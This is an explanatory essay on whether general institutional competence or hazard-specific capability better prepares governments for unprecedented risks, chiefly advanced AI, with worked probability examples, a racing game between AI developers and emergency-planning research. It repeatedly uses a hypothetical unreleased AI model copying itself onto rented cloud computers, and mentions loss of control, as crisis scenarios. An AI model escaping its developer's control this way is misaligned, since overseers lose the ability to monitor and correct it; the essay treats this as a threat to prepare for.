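# Whether general institutional competence helps with unprecedented technological risks

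## The question, its terms and the two main positions

Governments and charitable funders that want to protect people from the dangers of new technology can spend their money in two ways. They can make institutions better at their work in general, by hiring more capable civil servants, improving how agencies forecast and deliberate, and giving governments the means to carry out their decisions. Or they can build what one particular danger calls for, such as a laboratory that tests how much artificial intelligence (AI) models could help someone make a biological weapon. Experience gives some guidance on the right mix for familiar dangers, but people disagree about how much general competence helps with unprecedented ones. They argue most about advanced AI.

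*Improving decision making in key institutions*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, rates this work as possibly among the best ways to improve the long-term future, though with less confidence than some other causes, partly because the people consulted for the guide disagreed about what to do. The guide advises that someone who thinks climate change is by far the most urgent problem should probably work on cutting emissions rather than on making governments less short-sighted in the hope that climate policy will follow. It makes an exception for problems whose solutions cannot get through the existing decision-making process. The two kinds of work sometimes coincide, as when better corporate governance helps AI companies cooperate on safety.

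### General competence and its four tasks

General competence means how well an institution can notice problems of many kinds, judge them, decide what to do and carry out its decisions. Specific capability means the knowledge, staff, tools, access and legal powers built for one kind of danger.

Suppose that an AI model its developer has not yet released copies itself onto rented cloud computers. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this case to ask what a government would need. The first task is noticing the copying. The second is judging what the model can do and how much the escape matters. The third is deciding on a response, which requires an agency that is responsible for the problem and knows whom to consult. The fourth is carrying out the response, which requires legal power over the cloud companies and people who know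 how to use that power. A well-run government has habits that help with all four tasks, such as clear lines of responsibility, but these habits do not ensure that anyone is monitoring the data centre.

Reformers tend to work on one part of this sequence. Forecasting helps institutions notice and judge dangers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators have studied superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. A ministry could ask such people how likely a danger is and how soon it might come. Deliberation, in which people exchange reasons before settling on a view, helps groups such as cabinet committees or citizens' assemblies judge and decide. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, for example by taxing, hiring, inspecting and enforcing rules. It matters mostly at the last step, though inspectors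 also notice dangers.

State capacity can be measured without reference to any particular hazard. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a method for estimating how well a country could withstand harm from advanced AI, approximates it by tax revenue as a share of national income, the government's control of its territory, and the skill and impartiality of the public service. A trial of the framework on Australia combined these general measures with hazard-specific ones, such as stockpiles for health emergencies and the size of the cyber workforce. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI. Institutions and organisation form one of its six dimensions of readiness, while technical evaluation, verification and early warning come under other headings. A country could do well on the general measures and badly on the specific ones, and the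 dispute is over how much that would matter.

### Degrees of novelty

An unprecedented risk is a danger with no similar past case that could help people estimate its likelihood or learn the right response. Few dangers are new in every respect, so it helps to ask how new each one is.

An influenza pandemic is a new instance of a known danger. The strain is new, but earlier pandemics give a rough idea of how often they come, how the virus spreads and which measures slow it. A new kind of danger has no earlier cases of its kind to learn from. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of very capable AI, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick how policy-makers had handled past events that resembled the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly human breadth of ability. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle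 AGI?* (2013) classes the 2008 financial crisis as unprecedented in degree but not in kind, since financial crises recur.

The hardest case is a danger that may leave no chance to try again after it first occurs. Philosophers call the worst of these existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Toby Ord points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that they rule out any later recovery. Institutions mostly improve by failing, holding an inquiry and doing better next time, and they could not rely on that process against this sort of danger.

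COVID-19 falls between a familiar pandemic and a new kind of danger. Governments knew about pandemics and had seen other coronaviruses. But Mengesha and colleagues recount that an influenza pandemic topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The country's preparations did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which was the one new feature of the disease that upset the plan.

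The risks from advanced AI vary in how unprecedented they are. Police and security staff have already dealt with crimes like breaking into a hospital's computers, which a criminal might now use AI to do. Loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends that people did not choose and can no longer correct, would be a new kind of problem, and its worst versions would allow no second attempt. Opinions differ on how much warning would come first. In Luke Muehlhauser's collection of stated opinions, *Elites and AI*, the researcher Paul Christiano expects that before each hard problem of control, people will have met a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes. If he is right, institutions will get to practise. The cryptographer Wei Dai expects a last-minute scramble that will probably come too late.

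### Longtermism, and broad and targeted interventions

Many of the people who argue about this are longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, when deciding what to do now. Beckstead's (2013) doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argues that humanity may survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years, and that if so, the expected value of the future (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability) is astronomically great. It also argues that some things people could do now would shift the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount, where an expected improvement of one millionth is enough to count. It concludes that, from a global perspective, effects on the far future matter most. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish the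 minimal form that the standard arguments establish from an expansive form on which there are many ways of improving the far future. The case for general competence is easier to make on the expansive form. People who aren't longtermists also have reason to care about the question, since a catastrophe on this scale would kill people now alive.

Beckstead also supplied the distinction that frames the debate, between broad interventions, which try to improve the long-term future by raising the ability to meet many possible challenges, and targeted interventions, which work on one identified challenge. These form a spectrum. His example of a very broad intervention is better education for talented young people, and his example of a very targeted one is preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth. His talk the same year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (Beckstead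 2013), described the choice as one between addressing specific pivotal challenges and improving humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an entry in the effective altruism movement's wiki on the EA Forum, adds that promoting peace is broad because it could lower the risk of catastrophe along many causal paths. Each path may also be long, but that is not what makes the intervention broad, since an intervention can have many steps and only one path.

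Beckstead's thesis partly supports both positions. He thinks that people can sensibly list the largest threats to human survival and look for ways to reduce each one. But he thinks smaller lasting changes to the course of history are mostly impossible to identify in advance, and he suggests indirect means for those, such as better schooling, science and politics.

The broad/targeted distinction does not quite match the one between general competence and specific capability. "Broad" and "targeted" describe a funder's aim, and a funder with a targeted aim can use general tools, such as a team of good forecasters who work only on AI. 80,000 Hours suggests that some of the best reforms may be of this type.

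### The optimist's case

Optimists argue that nobody can say which danger will come, or in what form, so money spent preparing for a particular danger may well go to the wrong one, whereas more capable institutions help with any danger. The standard cautionary example is Britain's planning for pandemic influenza before Covid-19. The same reasoning supports all-hazards planning, which builds emergency plans on functions common to most disasters, such as warning and evacuation. It also supports the idea of resilience in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which uses the term for a society's capacity to adapt to advanced AI.

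Several recent proposals lean towards this view. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build strong regulatory institutions with flexible powers and good information, so that they can respond to both foreseen and unforeseen scenarios. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call for serious institutional reform and want resilience to be central to defences against AI, with alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) as only one part. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* warns that the US federal government will be unable to respond to existential challenges from AI if it keeps falling behind the private sector in using the technology. An essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, favours building general capacity within government over adding mandates and constraints, but it is about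 government's own use of AI and bears on catastrophe only indirectly.

Winter and Bullock's list of measures is less general than the slogans. It includes reporting duties for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers at those companies, testing of models before release, and standards for guarding model weights (the files that contain a trained model) against theft. Most of these are specific capabilities, so their disagreement with a sceptic would be about how much general and specific capability to build, and which to build first.

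Sinick took a purer form of the optimistic view in Muehlhauser's collection. He expected the most powerful people to be among the most rational and information about the danger to spread. He also expected powerful people to act out of self-interest, because an AI catastrophe would hurt them too. On that view, elites need no special preparation to do about as well as anyone could.

### The sceptic's three claims

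Sceptics reply with three claims, about knowledge, speed and judgment. They are separate, and evidence against one can leave the other two standing.

The claim about knowledge is that a new danger calls for facts, tools and trained people that general ability does not supply. Mengesha and colleagues tried to test something close to this. They listed 65 things a government might have to do in an AI crisis and 28 scenarios, and for each pairing asked whether a generically competent government could improvise the response in the time available. All but one of the 13 capabilities they rated mostly needed preparation in advance. They judged that existing institutions could handle part of the response to AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, but mostly could not do so for loss of control or seizures of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no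 substitute for any of them. These ratings are the expectations of a small, informed research team, which made at most two ratings for each capability and considers the results tentative. No government has yet been tested in such a crisis.

The claim about speed is that the danger may develop faster than institutions can respond. A competent agency might learn everything it needs to know, but a year too late. Winter and Bullock are optimistic about capacity, yet they supply the premises for this claim when they say that AI advances within months, that regulators developed alongside slower technologies, and that the capacity to govern well takes a long time to build. An optimist can answer that general competence includes making decisions quickly. That is true, but general competence does less to speed up recruiting specialists or passing a law.

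Technical judgment is the ability to weigh contested technical evidence and to tell which experts to believe. It differs from knowledge because an agency can have every relevant test result and still misread them all. AI developers publish thresholds at which they will treat a model as dangerous, but the thresholds differ between companies, and Mengesha and colleagues find no reliable way for anyone to confirm that a model has crossed one. An official who is good at weighing evidence on pensions may not know whether a model's clean test result is reassuring. In work for MIRI, Sinick gives the example of senior American officials who, before 2008, ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing, even though finance was their own field. This is a reason to doubt that general competence secures good judgment about rare disasters even in a familiar field, let alone an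 unfamiliar one.

### Necessary but not sufficient

A middle position holds that general competence is necessary but not sufficient. Research on climate change has reached a similar view. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' climate science panel, distinguishes generic elements of the capacity to adapt, such as education, income and health, from those specific to one impact, such as the institutions, knowledge and technology for dealing with drought. It describes the capacity to adapt as a precondition for effective action, but high income as neither a necessary nor a sufficient sign of that capacity. It also cites Tol and Yohe's finding that some elements cannot replace one another, so an economy is as vulnerable as its weakest link.

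An example with invented numbers shows why the weakest task matters to a funder. Suppose an institution succeeds only if it completes all four tasks, and its chance is 0.9 at noticing, deciding and carrying out but 0.2 at judging, each given success at the tasks before it. Its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 15 per cent. Perfecting the three strong tasks raises that only to 20 per cent, while raising judgment to 0.9 takes it to about 66 per cent. If carrying out were the weak task, the same calculation would favour spending on state capacity. So a funder cannot tell from the middle view alone where to spend the next pound. That depends on which task is weak for the danger and country in question.

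### What would count as evidence

The optimist's case depends on carry-over, the degree to which ability gained on familiar problems improves performance on a new one. To demonstrate it convincingly, researchers would have to measure general competence before the danger appeared, establish that the danger was new in the respects that matter, and show that the more competent institutions did better because of that competence, not luck or specific preparation. A government that beats a new virus with laboratories it built for the previous one has shown the value of specific capability rather than general competence. Carry-over can also be negative, as when officials do worse because they apply a well-learned routine to a problem it does not fit.

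No single kind of study meets all these conditions. Comparisons of countries during COVID-19 cover many governments facing a real threat, and can use excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above what earlier years would predict. But countries differ in the age of their populations, geography and other ways, and the comparisons cover only one disease. Forecasting tournaments keep exact scores and can assign training at random, but they test only noticing and judging, not carrying out decisions. 80,000 Hours also considers it unproven that anyone can reliably forecast complex events more than a few years ahead. Experiments on groups give the researcher control, but the participants hold no real power.

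Historical cases involve real governments and real stakes, but it is hard to find ones that resemble the arrival of AGI. MIRI listed six features that a past case should largely share with it: uncertain timing, little prior experience, a hard problem of global coordination, a need for careful work in advance, strong personal incentives for policy-makers, and worldwide consequences. The eradication of smallpox was a triumph of coordination, but people had known the disease for millennia. Climate change lacks the strong personal incentives, since the worst harm falls on poor people rather than on policy-makers. Governments' record on AI itself avoids the problem of resemblance, but so far it can show only whether they noticed, hired, legislated and tested, not whether any of that would hold in the worst case.

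## Arguments from theory: where general competence should and should not help

No government has yet faced the worst dangers from advanced AI, so much of the disagreement is about how competence should work in principle. Theory is relevant to all three of the sceptics' claims, though it is more useful for those about knowledge and speed than for the one about technical judgment. It can show which facts would settle a disagreement, such as how soon a danger is likely to arrive, but not what those facts are. The probabilities in the worked examples below are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

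### The argument from ignorance

The main theoretical case for broad work is that people are bad at guessing which particular problems will matter to later generations. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel with a telephone in it and sets out to help future people communicate over long distances as well as possible. He knows almost nothing about telephones, so he would waste his time trying to design one. Beckstead thinks he would do better to become a teacher, or to fight political and religious threats to science, and leave the invention to people who will know more.

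The story works only under three conditions, which Beckstead spells out. Later generations must want fast long-distance communication if it is possible at all, they must be far better at producing it, and people in 1500 must have no very effective way to work on it directly. He tells the story while discussing infinite value, to suggest that people who hope for an infinitely good outcome should mostly help humanity survive and flourish. His conditions are also a good test of whether the story applies to preventing catastrophes, though he did not offer it as a conclusion about that.

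In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, Tomasik (2013) considers an altruist in 1800 who knew nothing of most of modern economics, game theory, physics or biology. If he had bet on one specific issue that would matter centuries later, he would almost certainly have chosen wrongly. But he might have guessed correctly that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that let everyone gain from cooperating would matter. Tomasik doubts that people today can do much better at naming a concrete problem more than a few decades ahead, though he grants that anyone who could would have great leverage.

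The EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions quotes a harsher version by the essayist Gwern Branwen. In it, an Englishman in 1500 decides that nothing matters more than preventing the destruction of humanity, so he spends his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse. The research is worthless, whereas working, investing or making scientific discoveries would have added a little to the growth that eventually paid for vaccines and rockets. An EA Forum note credits the philosopher J. J. C. Smart with making the point decades before any of these authors, using Jeremy Bentham and Karl Marx as his examples.

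These writers agree that specific guesses fail but disagree about what to do instead. Branwen thinks his Englishman should have helped the economy grow, while Tomasik deliberately leaves economic growth and technology off his list of safe bets because he isn't sure that faster technology is good on balance. Only some of what they recommend, mainly Tomasik's call for better institutions, is general competence in the relevant sense.

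### When the danger already has a name

Ord replies, according to the EA Forum entry, that earlier centuries are a misleading guide because most existential risk now comes from technologies developed only since about the middle of the twentieth century. The Englishman in 1500 had no such technology to study, whereas someone today can find out what nuclear arsenals contain and what AI developers are building, and can therefore expect targeted work to achieve much more.

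Beckstead's conditions support Ord here. Future people will certainly want to avoid extinction, and they will probably know more about AI than anyone does now, but they can use that knowledge only if they exist. The telephone story also requires that nobody can do anything very useful directly today. Greaves and Tarsney list several direct options that already look useful, including technical safety tools for AI, pandemic preparedness and legal regulation of dangerous technologies.

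Beckstead himself saw part of this problem. In slides from his 2013 talk, which Tomasik quotes, he compared helping future people with a specific challenge to helping people in a foreign country that nobody has visited recently. He accepted that sometimes only people alive now can work on a problem, as with climate change, but thought this was less clearly true of risks from future technology. That view was more plausible in 2013 than it is now, because some of that technology is already in daily use.

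Ignorance about the far future also matters less for preventing extinction than for most other efforts to shape that future. Improving the politics of the year 2500 requires predicting a very long chain of causes, but a disaster that would leave nobody alive in 2500 may be only years away. Ord argues in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that action aimed at a near-future event can have an expected value that scales with humanity's entire potential. Beckstead likewise finds reducing existential risk attractive partly because it works even if people know very little about what the far future will be like.

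The historical stories also rely partly on hindsight. They compare worthless specific projects, such as the study of the Apocalypse, with broad goals that later turned out well. An altruist in 1800 could have made an excellent specific choice by promoting smallpox vaccination, which Edward Jenner had first tried four years earlier. People can also misinterpret broad aims. Another altruist of 1800 might have agreed with Tomasik about good institutions and concluded that the world needed more empires.

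The argument from ignorance still has some force after a danger has been named, because people can name a danger without knowing what form it will take, as British pandemic planners found. Similarly, an agency might build an excellent laboratory for testing whether AI models can help design a pathogen, but the laboratory would be little use against a model that copies itself onto rented computers. This is a reason to develop abilities that are useful against many AI dangers, such as staff who can examine any model and a legal power to demand information about it. It is a much weaker reason to pursue school reform or a better civil service as a response to AI.

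### Whether neglect favours targeted work

Ord also replies that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones, so people who disagree to a reasonable extent about the merits of the two should still favour the targeted kind. This argument relies on diminishing returns. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of spending on a given kind of work adds the same benefit. The value of an extra pound is then inversely proportional to current spending. If broad work has 10,000 times the funding, an extra pound there does as much good as an extra pound of targeted work only if doubling broad work is 10,000 times as valuable as doubling targeted work.

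That is a strong argument against giving a little more to education in general, but a much weaker one against the particular reforms that interest longtermists. 80,000 Hours guesses that only about 100 to 1,000 people work full-time on the kinds of institutional improvement it is most excited about, though it adds that many more researchers and consultants work on better decisions in a looser sense, such as by helping companies hire well. Funding better forecasting inside a security ministry is a broad intervention, but the vast sums spent on schools are little evidence of how neglected that work is.

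Whether work on institutional competence stays neglected depends partly on whether anyone can profit from it. 80,000 Hours treats businesses' failure to buy better forecasting as some evidence against its usefulness, but also notes that American law often counts prediction markets as illegal gambling. Nobody makes money by representing future generations, so reforms meant to do that are more likely to go unfunded.

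The argument from neglect also weakens as people act on it. Greaves and Tarsney stress that the usual calculations in favour of reducing technological risk concern the next bit of spending, and do not show how quickly returns would fall if spending rose greatly. Even if the calculations are right, carefully spending two per cent of global income might use up the exceptional opportunities. So targeted work may well deserve priority now, but not necessarily indefinitely.

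### Whether richer societies buy safety

Branwen's story also assumes that a richer and more capable society will turn its resources to the danger when it appears. The abstract of *Optimal existential risk reduction investment* (Branwen 2014) describes a model of the trade-off between growth and safety, and suggests that the best course may be to increase spending on safety gradually as wealth grows.

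Greaves and Tarsney attribute to Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) a more direct argument that growth itself reduces risk. He assumes that humanity is in a "time of perils", when technology is powerful enough to destroy civilisation and people have not yet learned to manage it. Faster growth would shorten this period. If the risk of extinction were 1 per cent each year, for example, humanity would have about a 61 per cent chance of surviving a 50-year period and a 78 per cent chance of surviving a 25-year one.

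But the benefit disappears if the danger comes from each new invention rather than from each passing year. A society that develops the same dangerous inventions in half the time then faces the same total risk, with less time to prepare for each one. Greaves and Tarsney call the growth argument inconclusive and give a case in which growth does harm. If the values of the most powerful governments and companies are slowly improving, faster growth could bring about AGI before those values have improved as much as they otherwise would have.

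The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts the usual estimates of the value of reducing existential risk, thinks the best argument for a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will later fall, is that richer societies will pay for safety. He still finds this argument weak. According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the model behind it treats consumption as the source of risk, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. The model also assumes that enough labour will reduce the risks, which is unclear, and real societies may not do what the model finds best.

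Beckstead's rough calculation shows how little would have to change for growth to matter. He supposes that the next century holds a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1 per cent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear one, and a 1 per cent chance that this causes extinction. If faster growth got humanity through the same period in 99 years instead of 100, the risk of war would fall by one hundredth, and extinction would become less likely by one in 100 million. He puts the expected length of humanity's future at ten billion years or more, so even this reduction is worth about 100 expected years of civilisation. He accepts that someone else's calculation might show a loss of 100 years, but he thinks the good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel out. However, a funder who doesn't know whether an effect is good or bad has no reason to pay for it.

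### How general and specific ability multiply

The case for better institutions need not depend on economic growth. Greaves and Tarsney think better decision-making in powerful institutions would "presumably" reduce technological risks, because those institutions would act against the risks more vigorously and effectively. They also suggest that more professional forecasters, and better systems for directing and using their work, could reveal which kind of organisation will build advanced AI first and how quickly its abilities will grow.

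Suppose a government meets a new danger and has a 0.8 chance of noticing it, a 0.2 chance of understanding it, a 0.6 chance of deciding well and a 0.7 chance of carrying out the decision. Each chance assumes success at the earlier steps. Understanding the danger includes both having the facts and judging them correctly, so the sceptics' claims about knowledge and judgment apply to this step. The government's overall chance of success is the product of the four numbers, about 0.067, or one in fifteen. A general reform might raise its chances of noticing, deciding and carrying out by a tenth of their present values. A specific programme might double its chance of understanding.

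| Invented example | Noticing | Understanding | Deciding | Carrying out | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.067 |
| General reform | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.089 |
| Specific programme | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.134 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.179 |

The specific programme does more good here, but the general reform adds about 4.5 percentage points when the government also has the programme, compared with about 2.2 by itself. The ability to understand a danger and the ability to act on it each make the other more valuable. A government with no chance of understanding the danger would gain nothing from the reform.

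The ranking reverses if the government already understands the danger fairly well. The general reform multiplies the overall chance by 1.1 three times, or by about 1.33 in total. If understanding starts above roughly 0.75, even perfect understanding would multiply the chance by less than that. The ranking also reverses if the specific programme raises understanding by less than a third of its present value.

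The number of dangers also matters, because the general reform improves the response to every danger by a third, while the programme doubles the chance of success against only one. If all dangers start from the same four numbers, the programme is the better choice only when its danger accounts for more than about a third of the total harm that good responses could prevent. 80,000 Hours' advice about climate change follows the same logic.

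All this assumes that the reform works as well on new dangers as on familiar ones, but its benefits may carry over only partly. If a reform that raises performance by a tenth on familiar tasks raises it by only a twentieth on unfamiliar ones, it improves the overall chance of success by about 16 per cent instead of 33. The programme is then the better choice whenever the danger it targets accounts for more than about 16 per cent of the preventable harm. So people who agree about how bad AI could be may still disagree about what to fund, because they differ on how well the reform's benefits will carry over.

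An optimist could fairly object to the way the example separates the tasks. Competent governments hire people who understand things and listen to them, so a general reform ought to improve understanding too. But if the reform also raises understanding by a tenth, the overall chance becomes 0.098, well below the specific programme's 0.134. To match the programme, the reform would have to raise understanding by half, from 0.2 to 0.3. Whether generally competent governments acquire specialist understanding that much faster than others is an empirical question.

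The example also leaves out how hard it is to get the reform and the programme adopted. 80,000 Hours warns that institutions are reluctant to adopt practices that take effort now, challenge people already in post and promise only distant or abstract benefits. It suspects that overcoming these bureaucratic barriers may matter more than inventing better techniques. Specific programmes meet resistance too, but a new testing team can often start work without the rest of the government changing its habits.

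### Reforms that arrive too late

Some people who work on AI risk accept that better institutions would help but put their own effort elsewhere, mainly because reforming a government may take decades and advanced AI may arrive sooner. They also find it hard to say which reforms would improve decisions in general, since the long-run effects of something like a new voting system depend on circumstances. They would rather work out which specific measures would most reduce the largest risks, and then ask which institutional changes would help governments assess and adopt those measures.

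How much the timing matters depends on how soon the danger is likely to arrive. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, if it has not arrived already. A reform that takes ten years will be ready in time only if the danger does not arrive during those years, and the chance of that is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. The chance is below half even though the average wait is about ten years, because a few very long waits pull the average up. The danger is more likely than not to have arrived by the end of the seventh year.

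A specific project that takes two years would finish before the danger arrived in 81 per cent of cases. The ten-year reform would therefore have to be about 2.3 times as useful, once complete, to be worth the same. If the danger had only a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, the reform would finish in time in about 82 per cent of cases and the project in 96 per cent. The reform would then need to be only about 1.2 times as useful. People who expect advanced AI soon and people who expect it late can therefore disagree about institutional reform even if they agree on everything else.

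This calculation underestimates the value of reform by giving unfinished reforms no value. Many reforms help before they are complete. For example, a ministry that plans to retrain all its analysts over ten years will have retrained some of them after two. AI tools may also shorten some reforms. But the calculation also overestimates the value of reform by treating a reform as useful on the day it is finished, before anyone has practised using it.

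Reformers reply that people who despair of governments should be more interested in changing how they work. They think effective altruists have mostly made small attempts to influence existing institutions. The reformers would rather fund experiments with new ones, such as charter cities, which have their own rules and administration, and futarchy, in which prediction markets help choose policies. Most of the experiments would fail, but other places could copy the successes. The reformers concede that fixing governance would take a long time and that AI might be a near-term problem, so their case is strongest if AI takes longer than expected or reform goes faster.

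Experiments with new institutions are less likely to help when time is short. Suppose ten experiments each have a 5 per cent chance of finding a much better institution. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent. But if testing takes five years and wider adoption another ten, and the danger has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the chance of having the new institution in use before the danger arrives is only about 8 per cent. If the danger's yearly chance is 2 per cent, the figure is about 30 per cent. A small accident might persuade governments to adopt reforms sooner, although people disagree about whether such warnings change much.

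Timing also affects which work should come first. Specific work is easier to aim well when the danger is close, because people can see what the technology looks like and which precautions fit it. General investments benefit from an early start, since people trained now can train others, and a reformed agency can make better choices for years afterwards. This suggests building general competence first and specific capability later, which makes sense for a distant danger. But most of the capabilities Mengesha and colleagues rated also need preparation in advance, and a government that waits until the danger is easy to see may not have time to train inspectors or pass a law. If the danger may be only a few years away, both kinds of work have to happen at the same time.

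### Competence serves whatever aims an institution has

So far the examples have assumed that an institution which becomes better at its work will use the improvement to reduce risk. Some effective altruists who study institutional reform question this assumption with a simple formula:

benefit = value-alignment × decision quality × other factors

Value-alignment is how closely an institution's aims match the general good. Decision quality is how well it chooses the means to its own ends. The result also depends on other factors, including how much power the institution has. When value-alignment is negative, meaning the institution's aims run against the general good, better decisions make the result worse.

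Suppose a public health agency has a value-alignment of 0.8 and a decision quality of 0.3. Leaving the other factors aside, it produces a benefit of 0.24, and doubling its decision quality doubles the benefit to 0.48. A company whose aims conflict with the public interest might have a value-alignment of −0.5 and a decision quality of 0.6, which gives an effect of −0.30. If consultants raise its decision quality to 0.9, the effect becomes −0.45.

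A common reply is that most institutions are at least mildly benign. They exist to benefit somebody, few set out to harm anyone, and many do good as a by-product of pursuing their own interests. The reply is probably right about the average institution, but institutions differ greatly in power. Suppose nine equally powerful organisations each have a value-alignment of 0.5, and a tenth has a value-alignment of −0.5 and twenty times the power of each of the others. Raising decision quality by 0.1 in all ten adds 0.45 through the first nine and subtracts 1.0 through the tenth. The reply therefore holds only if the most powerful institutions are benign, or at least the ones that adopt the reforms.

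Some reformers think that well-meaning organisations will adopt better tools first, because the tools spread through networks of like-minded people. Others point to well-run organisations that do great harm and well-meaning ones that are slow to change. A funder could avoid strengthening harmful organisations by helping only institutions with good aims, or by working on institutions' aims as well as their methods, but either approach is partly targeted work. 80,000 Hours considers it especially important to improve reasoning inside powerful companies and among people who work with risky technologies. It is also most important to check value alignment in these places.

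### When rivals gain by moving first

The more worrying case involves institutions that don't want a catastrophe. Suppose two companies are developing a powerful AI system, and each can either take care or rush. Being first is worth 20 to a company. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one rushes, it will be first. The chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent if both take care, and each company that rushes adds another 5 percentage points. Each company would lose 100 in a catastrophe.

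If both companies take care, each can expect a prize of 10 and a loss of 5, for a net of 5. If only one rushes, it can expect a prize of 20 and a loss of 10, for a net of 10, while the careful company can expect a net of −10. If both rush, each can expect a net of −5. Rushing is better by 5 whatever the rival does, so both companies rush, and each ends up with −5 instead of the 5 it would get if both took care.

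Better analysis inside either company would not stop them from rushing. A well-run company would see at once that rushing is to its advantage, which a badly run one might miss. More capable engineers would build the dangerous system sooner. Sinick's appeal to self-interest fails here because the managers rush even though they know a catastrophe would hurt them.

Self-interest can make a company slow down if its own loss from a disaster would be large enough. Rushing brings the company an extra 10 in expected prize money and an extra 5 per cent chance of disaster, so rushing is against the company's interest when that loss exceeds 200. If the true loss is 300 and the managers think it is 100, better judgment will make them slow down. This is the best case for optimists, because the institutions are racing only because they have misjudged the danger. But if the managers are right that the loss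 is 100, better judgment will only confirm their choice to rush, even though the loss to everyone else, including people not yet born, may be thousands of times greater. Which case better describes AI depends on how likely each developer thinks a disaster is and how much of the harm it would suffer itself.

So it matters which part of general competence a reform improves. In the 2013 slides that Tomasik quotes, Beckstead proposed improving people's coordination, capability, motives and information. He accepted that such broad work is likely to strengthen bad things as well as good ones. He thought greater capability and information would make people more able to do dangerous things, and that better coordination and motives might do so to a lesser extent. Tomasik is more doubtful about capability and information, since they speed up dangerous technology along with safety measures. Beckstead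 answered that faster technology also means faster countermeasures, which is true but helps only if the countermeasures arrive before the damage.

If the companies sign an enforceable agreement that penalizes rushing by more than 5, taking care becomes the better choice for each of them, whatever its rival does. General competence helps a government draft, negotiate and enforce such an agreement. But deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught. If inspectors detect rushing half the time, the penalty has to exceed 10, and if they detect it one time in ten, it has to exceed 50. Raising the detection rate requires inspectors with the specialist training and legal access to tell what a company's computers are doing.

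## Research on emergencies: all-hazards plans, new situations and exercises

Emergency managers have argued for decades about how much to prepare in general and how much to prepare for particular dangers. Unlike most people in this debate, they regularly find out how well their preparations worked. Their research bears mainly on the sceptics' claims about knowledge and judgment, and a little on those about speed. Nearly all of it concerns storms, epidemics, attacks and industrial accidents, so it can help show whether ability carries over from one known hazard to another, or to an extreme version of the same hazard. That is an easier test than a wholly new kind of danger.

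### How all-hazards planning works

All-hazards planners organise their work around the needs that emergencies create instead of around their causes. Different causes often create the same needs. After an earthquake or a hurricane, for example, people need shelter, food and a way out. Borell (2014), in *Manage everything or anything*, argues that writing a separate plan for each threat, such as earthquakes or chemical leaks, cannot work as a complete strategy, because nobody can list every threat to a community, let alone prepare separately for each.

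In a 1996 guide, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) listed eight functions that most or all emergencies require. For each function, the table gives examples of what planners can and cannot settle before they know what the emergency will be.

| Function | Planners can settle in advance | Depends on the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and control | Who takes charge, and where they meet | Which experts they need beside them |
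| Communication | Radios and contact lists linking the services | Whether the network survives |
| Warning | Sirens, phone alerts and who may trigger them | Instruments that detect the danger |
| Emergency public information | Spokespeople and channels | Whether people should leave or stay indoors |
| Evacuation | Routes and buses | Whether moving people would spread the harm |
| Mass care | Shelters, food and bedding | Whether crowding is safe |
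| Health and medical services | Extra beds and staff rotas | Vaccines, antidotes or decontamination |
| Resource management | How to request, buy and track supplies | Which supplies run short |

Sensible planners therefore add specific instructions for the hazards they consider most likely. They need to add less for a flood, where the general functions cover most of the response, than for an AI model that copies itself onto rented computers. In the AI case, the general functions would still give the government a command post, a contact list and a way to reach the public, but evacuation and mass care would be irrelevant, and most of the work would be specific to the danger.

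### Whether readiness for one hazard goes with readiness for another

If general preparation works, hospitals that are ready for one kind of emergency should tend to be ready for others. In *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness*, Adini, Goldberg and colleagues (2012) tested this in 24 general hospitals in Israel, looking at mass-casualty events, toxic chemical releases, and biological events such as pandemics.

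With the help of 229 experts, the researchers drew up a checklist of 490 items. Of these, 239 applied to every kind of emergency and the rest to only one kind. Items covered such things as whether the hospital had updated its written procedures in the past year and whether it had at least 15 protective masks immediately to hand. Sixteen inspectors read each hospital's procedures and then visited it. A hospital got full marks for a satisfactory item, 70 per cent for one that needed minor revision, 30 per cent for one that needed major revision, and nothing for an unsatisfactory one. The items that the experts considered most important carried 60 per cent of the total weight.

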